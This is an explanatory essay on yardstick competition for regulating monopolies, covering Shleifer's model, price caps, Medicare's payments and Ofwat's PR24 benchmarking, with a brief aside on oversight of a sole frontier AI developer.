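# Yardstick competition and the loss of benchmarks when only one firm exists

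## Why a regulator of a monopoly needs something to compare it with

Yardstick competition is a way to regulate monopolies by basing each firm's price, payment or rating on the results of comparable firms instead of its own. Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) formalized the idea, and regulators of water and electricity networks use versions of it today. It addresses a problem that arises whenever a public body oversees a single supplier.

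Suppose the only water company in a region reports that its yearly costs rose 10%, from £100 million to £110 million. Its managers blame energy prices and burst mains after a hard winter. The regulator's auditors will probably confirm that the company spent £110 million, but they cannot tell from its books alone how much a well-run company in the same place would have spent. If the rise was bad luck and the regulator refuses to let prices follow it, the company may run short of money to maintain its network. But if the regulator lets prices rise to cover inefficiency, customers pay for it and managers learn that they can be inefficient without penalty.

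The company is invented, but disputes of this kind are routine. Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, sets price controls for five years at a time. In December 2024 it set them for 16 companies. Five of these then asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to redetermine their controls, according to the CMA's *PR24 Final determinations summary*. Ofwat complained in *PR24 redeterminations expenditure allowances* (2025) that the five had brought new evidence wherever their costs had risen and none where costs had fallen. The CMA ruled in March 2026, granting £463 million of extra revenue, 17% of what the companies had requested, according to Oxera's *CMA PR24 water redeterminations* (2026). The other 83% was not necessarily padding, and the CMA also allowed a higher return on capital (4.20% against 4.03%), so the ruling was not purely about running costs. Even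 so, the award was more than £2 billion below what the companies had requested.

### Natural monopoly

In most markets a rival settles the question. If another firm can do the same work for less, it takes the customers, and nobody has to work out what the work ought to cost. Water mains and local power lines are different because a second network would duplicate the first. Joskow (2005), in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, defines a natural monopoly by cost: one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C is the cost function that every firm faces, and q₁ to qₖ are the outputs of k firms that add up to the market total Q, the condition is

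C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ).

The simplest case of natural monopoly is a firm with a fixed cost F and a constant cost c for each further unit. Its average cost, F/q + c, falls as output grows, and two firms would have to pay F twice. Falling average cost is sufficient for a natural monopoly but not necessary. Joskow gives the example C = 1 + q², where average cost rises once output passes 1. At a total output of 1.2, a single firm spends 2.44, while two firms that split the output evenly spend 2.72 in total. Two firms become cheaper only when total output exceeds about 1.41.

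So there can be a sound reason for having one supplier, and American antitrust law does not treat having monopoly power as illegal in itself. Governments have instead regulated prices and entry directly. Accepting a single supplier avoids paying F twice, but it also leaves the regulator without a rival's costs to use as evidence of what is possible.

### Circumstances and effort

*Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (Joskow 2014) distinguishes two sources of a firm's costs. The first is its circumstances, such as the technology available to it, the prices of its inputs, and whether its customers live in a dense city or are spread across the countryside. Managers can do little about these. The second is effort, meaning the work managers do to get the most out of those circumstances, such as renegotiating contracts, reorganising crews or closing a popular depot. Effort is a burden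 to the people who make it, and Joskow's example of a lack of effort is a manager who plays golf instead of looking for savings.

In a simple model, the firm's cost is C = β − e, where β is what its circumstances would make it spend without any effort to save, and e is the amount its effort saves. The regulator can see C but not β or e. A cost of £110 million is equally consistent with β = 115 and e = 5 (an easy region run with little effort) and with β = 130 and e = 20 (a hard region run well). More careful auditing gives a more accurate C but doesn't reveal β or e.

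The firm is much better informed than its regulator. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, attribute this to the firm's superior resources, day-to-day management of production and frequent contact with customers. Economists call this advantage private information, and it causes two problems. With adverse selection, or hidden information, the regulator cannot tell a high-cost firm from a low-cost one. With moral hazard, or hidden action, it cannot see how hard the managers are trying.

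A regulator cannot rely on a firm to reveal its true costs, because the firm will be allowed a higher price if the regulator believes its costs are higher than they are. Ofwat reports in *Econometric base cost models for PR24* (2023) that it invited companies to propose statistical models for predicting their own efficient costs. Fourteen companies submitted around 400 models, and each tended to suggest changes that would have raised its own allowance. Ofwat is a party to these arguments, so its account of the companies' motives is not neutral, but the pattern is what the theory predicts. The pattern can also arise without anyone lying, since a company with hilly terrain can sincerely believe that hills affect costs.

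Regulators can respond by putting the burden of proof on the firm. Ofwat's *Reference of the PR19 final determinations* (2020) defends this rule on the ground that companies know their costs and requirements better than the regulator does. This is reasonable, but a regulator that demands proof must be able to tell good proof from bad, which requires some idea of its own of what the work should cost.

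### Two ways of setting a price

Rate-of-return regulation, also called cost-of-service regulation, bases a firm's allowed revenue on its costs. In the American version, described in Joskow's 2005 survey, the regulator holds a public hearing called a rate case and adds up the firm's operating costs, the depreciation of its assets, an allowed return on the value of those assets, and taxes and other charges. For example, ignoring income tax, a firm might have operating costs of £60 million, depreciation of £15 million, a 6% return on assets worth £500 million (£30 million), and other charges of £5 million. The regulator would then set tariffs to let the firm collect £110 million.

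In its textbook form, this method eliminates adverse selection because the firm recovers exactly its actual costs, whatever its circumstances. But it removes the incentive to make an effort, since a manager who saves £1 lowers the firm's revenue by £1. Averch and Johnson pointed out in 1962 that the method can also distort investment. If the allowed return is higher than the firm's cost of capital, the firm profits from every extra pound it invests. With an allowed return of 6% and a cost of capital of 5%, an unneeded £100 million treatment works would add £1 million a year to profit. Joskow notes that attempts to confirm this effect from data have not been particularly successful, and that policymakers worry more about ordinary slack than about a bias towards capital.

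Under a price cap, the regulator instead fixes a price in advance and lets it change only with things outside the firm's control, such as general inflation. The firm keeps whatever it saves, at least until the cap is reset. Britain adopted this approach, called RPI-X, for its privatised utilities. Prices could rise by retail price inflation minus X, a target for productivity improvement, and the regulator reset the cap about every five years.

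Joskow's 2014 chapter puts both methods into a single formula for the revenue R that the regulator allows:

R = a + (1 − b)C

Here a is a fixed sum, C is what the firm actually spends, and b is the firm's share of any overspend or saving. The formula describes rate-of-return regulation when b = 0, a price cap when b = 1, and a sharing scheme when b is in between. Suppose the regulator believes an efficient company would spend £100 million. The 10% rise then works out as follows.

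| Scheme | a (£m) | b | Revenue if cost is £100m | Revenue if cost is £110m | Who bears the extra £10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of return | 0 | 0 | £100m | £110m | Customers |
| Sharing | 50 | 0.5 | £100m | £105m | Half each |
| Price cap | 100 | 1 | £100m | £100m | The firm |

The cap solves the problem of slack, but the regulator must somehow work out the 100 in the second column. If it sets the cap at £110 million for a firm that could manage on £100 million, customers overpay by £10 million a year. If it sets the cap at £95 million, even a perfectly efficient firm loses money and eventually cannot maintain its pipes. Because the regulator must keep the service running, when it is uncertain it will set the cap high enough for the firm to cope even if its circumstances are as bad as it claims. *Market power and regulation* (2014), the popular account of the work for which Jean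 Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics, describes the same trade-off, that caps give firms a strong motive to cut costs but may also permit excessive profits.

If a regulator bases a firm's price cap on the firm's own past costs, the firm has less reason to economise in the years it expects the next cap to be based on. Joskow reports that British companies under RPI-X appeared to make their greatest cost reductions early in each period and to ease off as the next review approached.

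Even under rate-of-return regulation, which reimburses a firm's costs, the regulator in practice needs an estimate of what those costs should be. American regulators may refuse to pass on costs that they judge unreasonable, and Joskow's 2005 survey lists how they reach that judgement. They compare the firm's costs with those of similar firms, hire experts to judge its spending against industry norms, or have their accountants search the books for items such as baseball tickets for the chief executive's family. Only the search of the books requires no knowledge of other firms, and it will not catch a maintenance programme that costs a fifth more than it should.

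Regulators also combine the two methods more than textbooks suggest. In a later review of American electricity regulation, Joskow found that no regulator there relies on a simple price cap alone for local distribution companies. Regulators typically hold formal reviews every three to five years, when they again use the firm's costs to set new starting prices.

A regulator can also offer the firm a menu of contracts and learn from its choice, as Laffont and Tirole showed in 1986. A firm that knows it can cut costs picks something close to a price cap and keeps the savings, while a firm with high costs it cannot easily cut picks something close to reimbursement. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a regulator needs outside comparisons at all. But the low-cost firm must keep some excess profit, or it would choose the contract meant for a high-cost firm, and the high-cost firm makes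 less effort than it should. To write the menu, the regulator must also know beforehand the range within which the firm's costs could lie and how likely each part of that range is, and it usually knows this from having seen other firms. Regulators, at least in the United States, have not taken to the idea. Joskow went through perhaps 100 regulatory orders, reports and similar documents for his later review and found that they rarely if ever mention such menus.

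### The comparator

A comparator is a firm or unit whose results an overseer uses to judge another, and it need not be a competitor. A water company in the north of England cannot sell to households in Kent, but its spending on pumps and pipes is evidence of what they should cost in Kent. According to the entry *Yardstick Regulation* in the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, an online reference work, regulators can put pressure on suppliers that face no direct competition by basing their prices on the cost performance of comparable firms.

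If a second firm has the same β in the equation above, the regulator can subtract one firm's cost from the other's. The circumstances cancel, leaving the difference in effort. Suppose the neighbours of the company in the opening example went through the same winter, paid the same energy prices and saw their costs rise by 9% or 10%. The managers' explanation then looks sound. If the neighbours' costs rose by only 3%, about seven points of the company's increase still need explaining. The managers may have a good explanation, such as older mains, and the regulator now knows what to ask them about.

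Comparison can favour the firm. When South East Water claimed for higher costs, the regulator, Ofwat, checked the claim against its own unit cost benchmarks. *Cost change draft determination 2026 South East Water* (2026) records that this check led Ofwat to increase the company's allowance for one part of the claim, growth in water resources.

Cost is the easiest thing to compare, but regulators also need to compare quality. A firm under a tight price cap can save money by letting its service deteriorate, which Joskow's 2014 chapter calls a classic problem with pure price caps. It also warns that comparisons that leave out quality can mislead, because a firm that skips maintenance will look efficient for a while. Regulators therefore also gather figures on quality, such as equipment failures and customers' power cuts, which they can compare across firms as they do costs.

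The same problem arises with safety. A year without a serious accident may reflect care, mild weather or luck, and the operator knows far more than the regulator about which it was. If anything, the regulator is worse off than with costs, because auditors can add up invoices but near misses leave no equivalent record. Accident rates, faults found at inspection and repair times are all more informative when the regulator can compare them with a similar operator's figures. Such comparisons show only relative safety, however, and the safest of several operators may still not be safe enough.

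### A sole developer of frontier AI

The same question could arise for artificial intelligence. A frontier AI developer is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability. A sole developer would be the only one an overseer could inspect, though rivals might exist in other countries beyond its reach. The market could produce a sole developer if the fixed cost of training a leading model grew until only one firm could recover it, which is the F of the natural monopoly on a very large scale. Governments could also create one by gathering the work into a single national or international project, and people who study the subject disagree about whether that would be safer than having several projects.

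In 2026 no developer is in that position. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete at the frontier, so an overseer that wants to know whether one company's safety failures were avoidable can at least compare it with others using similar technology. The overseer of a sole developer would face the same problem as the regulator judging the water company's 10%. It would have only the developer's own records to help it decide whether a rise in failures came from the difficulty of the work or from carelessness.

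## Setting a firm's price by other firms' costs

To find out what an efficient monopoly would spend, Shleifer proposed looking at identical monopolies elsewhere and paying each one according to what the others spend.

### The model

In a model of yardstick competition, n towns each have their own water company and are too far apart for any company to sell in another's town. Every company faces the same demand curve Q(p), the number of units customers buy at price p. A company can lower c, its cost of supplying one more unit, by first spending money on things like better pumps or leak detection. It must spend F(c) to bring its unit cost down to c, and each further reduction costs more than the last.

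In Armstrong and Sappington's presentation of the model, the regulator can see each company's unit cost and how much the company spent to reach it, but doesn't know the shape of either curve. For example, it can see that a company spent £320 to reach a unit cost of £12, but not what the unit cost would have been if the company had spent £500.

A company that sells Q units has a total cost of cQ + F(c). Lowering c by a penny saves a penny on each of the Q units, so it is worth doing for as long as the extra spending comes to less than Q pennies. At the efficient level the two are equal. Customers should also pay exactly c per unit, because a higher price would turn away people who value the water at more than it costs to supply. Putting the two requirements together gives the efficient point:

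Q(c) + F′(c) = 0

F′(c) is the slope of the spending curve. It is negative, because spending falls as the unit cost the company settles for rises. A regulator that knew both curves could solve this equation and order every company to reach the answer. Shleifer's regulator knows neither curve, so it announces a rule for paying each company i:

- the price pᵢ is the average unit cost of the other n − 1 companies
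- the transfer Tᵢ, a lump sum from public funds, is the average of what the other n − 1 companies spent on lowering their costs.

The company needs the transfer because a price equal to unit cost leaves nothing to pay for the pumps.

### Why each firm minimises its own cost

Company i's profit is its revenue from customers plus the transfer, less its total cost:

profit = [pᵢQ(pᵢ) + Tᵢ] − [cᵢQ(pᵢ) + F(cᵢ)]

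The left-hand bracket comes entirely from the other companies' figures, so company i cannot change it. It can raise its profit only by reducing the right-hand bracket, which is its own total cost, and it does this by choosing the cᵢ at which Q(pᵢ) + F′(cᵢ) = 0.

This is nearly the efficient condition, except that the quantity depends on the price pᵢ rather than on the company's own cost. The companies are identical, so suppose they all settle on the same unit cost c. The average of the others' unit costs is then c, so the price is also c, and the condition becomes Q(c) + F′(c) = 0. The transfer equals F(c), exactly what each company spent. Revenue plus the transfer equals total cost, so no company earns an excess profit.

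Armstrong and Sappington report that the efficient outcome is the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, meaning the only common choice from which no company could gain by departing alone. If the companies all settled on a higher cost, any one of them could cut its own cost, still receive a payment based on the others' higher costs, and keep the difference. This assumes that the companies don't agree to keep their costs high, and that one company's savings don't also lower the others' costs.

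### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Demand is 100 units at any price, and F(c) = 5(20 − c)², so a company that spends nothing has a unit cost of £20. The slope F′(c) is −10(20 − c), and setting 100 − 10(20 − c) to zero gives c = 10. The table shows a company's profit at several levels of unit cost, first when every other company's unit cost is £12 and then when it is £10.

| Unit cost c | Spending F(c) | Total cost | Profit if others are at £12 | Profit if others are at £10 | Profit if repaid its own cost |
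|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £0 | £2,000 | −£480 | −£500 | £0 |
| £16 | £80 | £1,680 | −£160 | −£180 | £0 |
| £12 | £320 | £1,520 | £0 | −£20 | £0 |
| £10 | £500 | £1,500 | £20 | £0 | £0 |
| £8 | £720 | £1,520 | £0 | −£20 | £0 |

When the other companies have a unit cost of £12, a company receives £1,520, made up of £1,200 from customers and a transfer of £320. If it cuts its own unit cost to £10, its total cost falls to £1,500 and it keeps £20. It would lose by going on to £8, because it would spend another £220 to save £200. Every other company has the same opportunity, and once all of them have moved to £10, the payment to each falls to £1,500 and the £20 profit disappears. Customers and taxpayers then receive the whole saving, although each company was only pursuing its own profit.

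The example is simpler than the general case because demand is fixed, which makes a unit cost of £10 a company's best choice whatever the others do. If customers buy less at higher prices, companies reach the efficient cost gradually. Suppose demand is 150 − 5p, which is again 100 units at a price of £10. When the other companies' unit costs are £12, the price is £12 and a company sells only 90 units. A saving per unit is worth less on 90 units than on 100, so the company's best choice is a unit cost of £11. If all the companies move to £11 and the regulator updates the price, the best choice becomes £10.50, then £10.25, and so on towards £10.

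The regulator does not need the formula for F. Under the price cap described earlier, it had to work out what an efficient company would spend, but here the companies reveal this by trying to beat one another's costs. The regulator does need to be sure that the companies are alike, and it needs public money for the transfers. Many regulators have no such money, and Armstrong and Sappington note that the best price for a single product is then the firm's average cost, including F. A yardstick version would set each company's price at the others' average total cost per unit, which is £15.20 when their unit costs excluding F are £12 and £15 when they are £10.

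### What happens with one firm

With only one company (n = 1), the average over the other companies is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by n − 1, which is zero. The obvious substitute is the company's own costs, which amounts to rate-of-return regulation. The last column of the table shows that the company then earns zero profit at every unit cost. If cutting costs takes its managers any effort, they will choose a unit cost of £20, and the public will pay £2,000 for something that could cost £1,500.

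One other company is enough to restore the incentive in full. With n = 2, the average over the others is the other company's figure, and the same proof holds. Adding more identical companies improves nothing, because the model leaves out luck and hidden differences between companies. Both affect real companies, so regulators have good reason to want more than one comparator.

If the regulator includes the company's own cost in the average, the share of a saving that the company keeps falls more gradually as the number of companies, n, falls. A company that saves £1 lowers its payment by £1/n and keeps the rest. In the formula R = a + (1 − b)C, where b is the share of a saving that the firm keeps, b is then 1 − 1/n. A company in a group of ten keeps 90p of each pound it saves, one in a pair keeps 50p, and one on its own keeps nothing.

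A regulator could compare a lone company with its own past. Armstrong and Sappington point out that observing one monopolist repeatedly can serve the same purpose as observing several, if conditions stay the same and the monopolist is short-sighted. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the British companies that seemed to reduce their efforts before each price review were not short-sighted.

### Firms that differ

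Because no two real monopolies are identical, Shleifer extended the mechanism to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe and adjust for.

In the invented example with fixed demand, suppose one company serves a hilly district where pumping adds £2 to the cost of each unit, however well the company is run. At best, it still spends £500 and has a unit cost of £12, for a total cost of £1,700. If the regulator pays it £1,500, the efficient cost on flat ground, it loses £200 a year because of the hills. An allowance of £2 per unit covers this loss. The company still has an incentive to cut costs, because it cannot change its hills and so cannot earn a larger allowance by being wasteful.

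It is hard for the regulator to know that the right figure is £2. Armstrong and Sappington write that a regulator would need detailed knowledge of the differences between firms to get the ideal result, and that a poor adjustment can bring hardship to some firms and large profits to others. An allowance of £5 would give the hilly company £300 a year. Where demand responds to price, mistakes can also weaken the incentive to cut costs, because a price set too high reduces sales, and a firm that sells less gains less from each penny it cuts from its unit cost. Shleifer's extension therefore brings back some of the problem that the basic model removed, since the regulator has to know something about the technology. It may need to know only how costs vary with terrain, which it can try to estimate by regression from the companies' own figures.

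Luck, which the basic model leaves out, causes similar trouble. If a flood adds £3 to one company's unit cost, that company loses £300 under the rule even if its managers did everything right. Owners who dislike risk will want compensation for bearing such losses, so the regulator does better to soften the rule and have the company bear only part of them. Armstrong and Sappington cite a 1984 result by Mookherjee that risk-averse firms generally cannot reach the ideal outcome unless the same luck affects them all. Even so, it is generally still worthwhile to tie each firm's reward partly to the others' performance.

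### Medicare's fixed payments

Shleifer wrote that Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, had begun paying hospitals in a way very similar to his mechanism.

Until 1983, Medicare reimbursed hospitals after treatment for their reasonable charges, and its spending grew far faster than consumer prices. The government then switched to a flat rate for each admission (Tangerås, 2002, *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*). Medicare bases the rate on the national average cost of treating patients in the same diagnostic group, and adjusts it for local wages and for whether the hospital is urban or rural. These are observable differences of the kind that Shleifer's extension covers. If the rate for an operation is $10,000, a hospital that can do it for $9,000 keeps $1,000, and one that spends $12,000 loses $2,000. As hospitals cut costs, the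 national average and the rates should fall, passing the savings to taxpayers.

Unlike the model, Medicare pays a single rate per case rather than a price plus a transfer, and it includes each hospital's own costs in the national average. With so many hospitals, though, a hospital's costs have only a tiny effect on its own rate.

Tangerås cites figures showing that the average Medicare patient's hospital stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, with no sign that patients were sicker when they left. The new payments began only in 1983, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Still, shorter stays would be expected from hospitals that no longer earned more by keeping people longer, and the government thought well enough of the scheme to extend it to outpatients in 2000.

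As with price caps, the worry was about quality. A hospital might discharge patients too early, and the yardstick does not correct this if all hospitals do it. But a hospital also earns the flat rate for every admission, so it may treat patients well to attract more of them. Tangerås concludes that the net effect on quality should be ambiguous in theory. He cites a 1991 review by Feinglass and Holloway that found little direct, generalisable evidence of harm to Medicare patients. This is only mildly reassuring, because quality is hard to measure and a modest decline could easily have gone unnoticed. Tangerås adds that it would be a coincidence if a scheme that rewards only low cost produced the right level of quality.

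His own answer is to regulate cost and quality together, using a public quality indicator. In his model, comparing firms lowers costs and raises quality. A regulator facing a single firm tolerates some slack and some loss of quality to limit the profit the firm makes from its private information. Comparison reduces that profit, so the regulator can demand greater efficiency and higher quality.

### Letting an inefficient firm fail

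The incentive in Shleifer's rule comes from the losses in the table as much as from the gains. A company that stays at £20 when the others are at £10 receives £1,500, spends £2,000 and loses £500. The rule works only if the regulator is prepared to let a company that keeps making such losses run out of money. If the regulator covers the £500, the company is back in the last column, repaid whatever it spends. Managers who expect this rescue have no more reason to cut costs than they would without the yardstick.

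This is a problem of commitment. The regulator wants the company to believe that there will be no rescue, but once the money is gone and a town depends on the pumps, a rescue may well be the better choice. *Fragile Commitments* (1992), an article on utility regulation, cites the economist Thomas Schelling's description of bargaining power as the "power to bind oneself" and notes that many models in the field attribute inefficiency to regulators' lack of this power.

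Having several companies makes the threat easier to believe. The regulator can transfer the failing company's operating rights to another supplier, which Armstrong and Sappington discuss as second sourcing. The new operator may already serve other markets, and in a yardstick industry the regulator knows which firms run well. The town keeps its water, and only the failed company's owners and managers lose. It is also fairly clear who is to blame for a loss, because if nine similar companies manage on £1,500, the tenth will struggle to argue that £2,000 was unavoidable.

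A sole supplier is in a much stronger position. Suppose a regulator has found out, without any comparators, that the efficient cost is £1,500, and announces that it will pay no more. The company spends £2,000 anyway and asks for the other £500. The regulator can pay or see the service stop, and if a stoppage would cost customers more than £500, it will probably pay. The company can foresee this, so even a perfectly accurate benchmark gives it little incentive to control its costs if the regulator would not impose the penalty for missing it.

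In practice the regulator would also lack an accurate benchmark, so refusing a rescue might ruin a company that was already doing as well as any company could. A regulator who is unsure about this has a defensible reason to agree to the rescue.

A sole supplier can, however, go bankrupt without the service stopping, because its pipes and pumps remain. The government could let the shareholders lose their money and appoint someone else to run the assets, and that prospect might discipline the owners. The threat is believable if the company's value lies mostly in physical plant that any competent engineer can operate. It is much less believable if the value lies in the knowledge of the present staff and nobody outside the company has done the work before. The government would then have to rehire largely the same people, perhaps under new owners, and the managers would know that.

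The power to replace a supplier can also do harm. Armstrong and Sappington explain that a regulator that cannot bind itself may use a second source to take away nearly all the profit the incumbent makes from low costs. An incumbent that expects this will not work hard to lower its costs. In such cases, everyone can be better off without a second source. Firms therefore have to believe that the regulator will not rescue a bad performer or take away a good performer's reward.

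### Comparing reports instead of costs

Shleifer's rule compares firms' actual spending, but a regulator can also compare what firms report about themselves. Armstrong and Sappington describe a simple version of this approach, drawn from Demski and Sappington (1984) and Crémer and McLean (1985), in which effort plays no part and the only difficulty is that firms may lie.

Two firms, A and B, operate in separate markets. Each firm's unit cost is either low or high, and only that firm knows which. Their fixed costs are public knowledge. The probability that B's unit cost is low is φL when A's is low and φH when A's is high. The firms work in similar conditions, so their unit costs are positively correlated and φL is greater than φH.

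Suppose for the moment that B tells the truth. If A reports a low cost, the regulator sets A's price at the low cost and pays a transfer equal to its fixed cost F, which leaves A with no excess profit. If A reports a high cost, the regulator sets the higher price and makes the transfer depend on B's report. A receives a generous sum, T(high), when B also reports a high cost, and a much smaller one, T(low), which may be negative, when B reports a low cost. The regulator picks the two sums so that an honest high-cost firm breaks even on average:

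φH T(low) + (1 − φH) T(high) = F

A low-cost firm that lies must expect to receive much less than F:

φL T(low) + (1 − φL) T(high) ≪ F

The shortfall must be at least as large as A's gain from lying, which is the difference between the high and low cost multiplied by the number of units it sells at the higher price. Both conditions can hold because a low-cost firm considers the bad outcome more likely than a high-cost firm does. Its own cost is low, so it expects that B's probably is too, and that B's report will expose the lie.

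In another invented case, a firm sells 100 units, has fixed costs of £500 and has a unit cost of either £10 (low) or £12 (high). A low-cost firm that claims to have a high cost gains £2 per unit, or £200 in total. The table shows the smallest rewards and penalties that deter this lie at three degrees of correlation. These rewards and penalties are the profits and losses of an honest high-cost firm after it has paid its fixed costs.

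| Chance that B is low-cost if A is | | Result for an honest high-cost firm | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **low-cost (φL)** | **high-cost (φH)** | **B reports high** | **B reports low** |
| 75% | 25% | gains £100 | loses £300 |
| 55% | 45% | gains £900 | loses £1,100 |
| 51% | 49% | gains £4,900 | loses £5,100 |

In every row, the honest firm breaks even on average and the liar gains nothing. With no correlation, φL equals φH, so the left-hand sides of the two conditions are the same and no payments can satisfy both. Surprisingly, any correlation above zero is enough in theory.

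The bottom row may explain why regulators don't do this. An honest firm with sales of £1,200 faces a 49% chance of losing £5,100. It would accept only if it were indifferent to risk, caring only about its average result. It would also need enough money to pay the penalty, and a legal cap on penalties would rule the scheme out. The regulator must also know the probabilities accurately. If the true value of φH in the bottom row is 50% rather than 49%, the honest firm loses £100 on average and will refuse to take part. The same one-point error in the top row costs it £4. The scheme is therefore most practical for firms whose costs move closely together, but a plain comparison of costs also works well for those firms.

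B's honesty was an assumption, but the regulator can apply the same scheme to B, using A's reports. Each firm then does best by telling the truth, as long as the other does. Both would do better if they always claimed high costs, because each would collect the reward every time. The regulator has to design the scheme to guard against this.

Tangerås describes a gentler variant with a bonus. In his model, a firm's productivity depends partly on industry conditions and partly on its own circumstances. The regulator offers a bonus to any firm that looks productive while the other does not. In a good year neither firm wants to be the one that lags, so both perform well and neither collects the bonus. This stops firms from passing off a good year for the industry as a bad one, but a firm can still profit from hiding its own circumstances.

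Comparing firms may also reduce the need for long-term promises that good results will not lead to a harsher contract later. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* shows that a regulator's inability to commit to long-term contracts makes no difference when there is some competition between regulated firms and their private information is correlated. This is probably because the comparison already reveals what the firms know in each period, leaving them nothing to hide. The result weakens when there is a limit on how much a firm can be made to pay. Short-term contracts then do worse than a binding long-term contract, although a long-term contract that the parties can renegotiate still does as well as the binding one. Real penalties always have some limit, so long-term contracts remain useful even to regulators with several firms to compare, while a regulator with only one firm cannot use comparison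 to reduce its need for them.

Later theorists have reduced the information the regulator has to ask for. In *Regulating Oligopolistic Competition*, Yang and Zentefis (2023) study a handful of firms that compete for the same customers and have private information about their costs. In the best policy they find, the regulator asks the firms only for their prices, then taxes or subsidises each firm and caps its price at a level that depends on its competitors' posted prices. Unlike the firms in Shleifer's isolated towns, these firms compete with each other, but each firm's cap still comes from other firms' figures, so a firm without competitors would have no such cap.

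The other report can come from a company that is not yet operating. In Armstrong and Sappington's account of second sourcing, a potential supplier reports what its costs would be, and the regulator can end the incumbent's right to operate if the incumbent reports high costs and the potential supplier reports low ones. This may be the closest thing to a peer that a sole supplier has. But the potential supplier's figure is a forecast by a firm that wants the contract, and it is informative only if that firm knows the work well enough to estimate its cost and could take over.

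## Building a comparison between unlike firms

Shleifer's extension covers firms that differ, as long as the regulator can work out how each difference affects costs. Ofwat has to do this for the 16 water companies it regulates, which vary in size and terrain. In its 2024 price review (PR24), Ofwat used cost models to calculate five-year allowances for routine work. According to Oxera, these came to £8.9 billion for Thames Water and £162 million for Hafren Dyfrdwy, a small company in Wales. The average of the other companies' costs would be far too low for Thames Water and far too high for Hafren Dyfrdwy. Ofwat therefore predicts what a typical company would spend in each company's circumstances and judges actual spending against that prediction.

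### Comparators and cost drivers

Ofwat first divides spending into base costs, which cover running the service and maintaining pipes and treatment works, and enhancement costs, which pay for improvements such as meeting a new pollution limit. It allowed £104 billion in total for 2025 to 2030, against £62 billion for the previous five years, according to the CMA's *Final Determinations* (2026). Base costs suit comparison better because every company does much the same routine work each year, and Ofwat's statistical models covered about 80% of them. Ofwat compared similar enhancement projects across companies where it could, and its staff examined the plans in detail where a project had no counterpart.

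The comparators were the companies. The CMA counts ten that handle both water and sewage and six that supply only water. The water models had 17 units because they treat Bristol separately from South West Water, with which it has merged. Yearly figures from 2011/12 to 2023/24 gave a little over 200 observations for water. But a company's hills and towns hardly change from one year to the next, so extra years of data add little information about how terrain affects cost, and the sample for that purpose is closer to 17.

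A cost driver is a measurable feature of a company or its area that makes the service cheaper or more expensive to provide. Ofwat proposed drivers such as the size of treatment works, population density and urban rainfall, which runs off streets into sewers. Ideally, a driver is something managers cannot change, such as urban rainfall. The number of booster pumping stations per kilometre of pipe is more doubtful, since hills make them necessary but engineers decide how many to build. Leaving them out penalises companies in hilly areas, but including them gives every company a small reason to build more.

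Many combinations of cost drivers are defensible. Severn Trent's *Improving Ofwat's cost models for use at PR24* (2023) alone contains 110 of the roughly 400 models that companies proposed. CEPA (2023), a consultancy that Ofwat hired, worked with Ofwat's staff to review the models from the previous price review. Ofwat used 24 models for water and 7 for wastewater, and averaged their predictions. Many of these models differ only in how they measure the same driver, such as density.

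### Three techniques

The models are regressions. A regression finds the line that best fits the costs of all the companies, usually in logarithms:

ln C = α + β₁ ln x₁ + β₂ ln x₂ + … + u

Here C is a company's cost, the x's are its cost drivers, each β measures how strongly a driver affects cost, and u is the gap between actual and predicted cost. (These β's are not the β of the earlier equation C = β − e.) In the water model that the CMA eventually used, the coefficient on average pumping head, the height to which pumps must lift the water, is 0.096. Doubling that height therefore raises predicted cost by about 7%, other things being equal.

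Regression puts the line through the middle of the data, so the gaps average roughly zero. It doesn't distinguish between the possible causes of a gap. A regulator that treats all of u as inefficiency therefore assumes there was no luck, measurement error or missing driver.

Stochastic frontier analysis drops that assumption by splitting the gap into noise, which can raise or lower cost, and inefficiency, which can only raise it. The analyst has to assume a shape for each, typically a bell curve for noise and half of a bell curve for inefficiency. If the gaps have a long tail on the high-cost side, the technique attributes the tail to inefficiency. With 17 companies, it is hard to tell a long tail from two or three unlucky firms, so the estimated split may be unreliable.

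Data envelopment analysis looks for a combination of real firms that would do the same work for less, without using an equation for cost. Suppose firm A serves 100,000 homes for £50 million and firm B serves 200,000 for £90 million. An equal blend of the two would serve 150,000 homes for £70 million, so a firm C that spends £80 million on 150,000 homes could apparently spend 12.5% less. In its basic form the technique treats the whole gap as inefficiency, and one firm with good luck or misreported data can move the benchmark for many others. It also rates a firm as fully efficient if nothing in the data resembles it, so a firm on its own would always score 100%.

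### From predicted cost to allowed revenue

The regulator can divide each company's actual cost by its predicted cost. A ratio below 1 means the company spent less than the model predicts. In an invented example, seven companies each have a predicted cost of £100 million a year.

| Actual cost ÷ predicted cost | Actual cost | Allowance at the upper quartile | Surplus or shortfall if spending does not change |
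|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | £88m | £95.5m | +£7.5m |
| 0.94 | £94m | £95.5m | +£1.5m |
| 0.97 | £97m | £95.5m | −£1.5m |
| 1.00 | £100m | £95.5m | −£4.5m |
| 1.03 | £103m | £95.5m | −£7.5m |
| 1.08 | £108m | £95.5m | −£12.5m |
| 1.10 | £110m | £95.5m | −£14.5m |

The upper quartile is the point a quarter of the way down the list from the most efficient firm. Among seven firms it falls halfway between the second and the third, at 0.955, so a firm with a predicted cost of £100 million receives an allowance of £95.5 million. If the regulator used the best firm as its benchmark, the allowance would be £88 million, and with the median firm it would be £100 million. The regulator cannot determine from the statistics which benchmark is right. Ofwat chose the upper quartile for base costs in PR24, calculating it from the last five years of spending, and calls the resulting cut the catch-up efficiency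 challenge.

Unlike Shleifer's rule, this one lets a firm's own figures into its benchmark. If the firm at 0.97 cuts its costs to 0.95, the benchmark falls to 0.945. The firm has saved £2 million a year, but its allowance at the next review is £1 million lower. A firm at 1.08 that improves to 1.00 leaves the benchmark where it was. (Both cases ignore any change in the regression itself.)

Ofwat then cut allowances by 1% a year for the frontier shift, the improvement it expects even from the most efficient companies. In the example, this reduces the £95.5 million to £90.8 million by the fifth year. Ofwat also considered claims from companies that believed the models had missed something about them. It accepted 28 of the 64 claims in full or in part.

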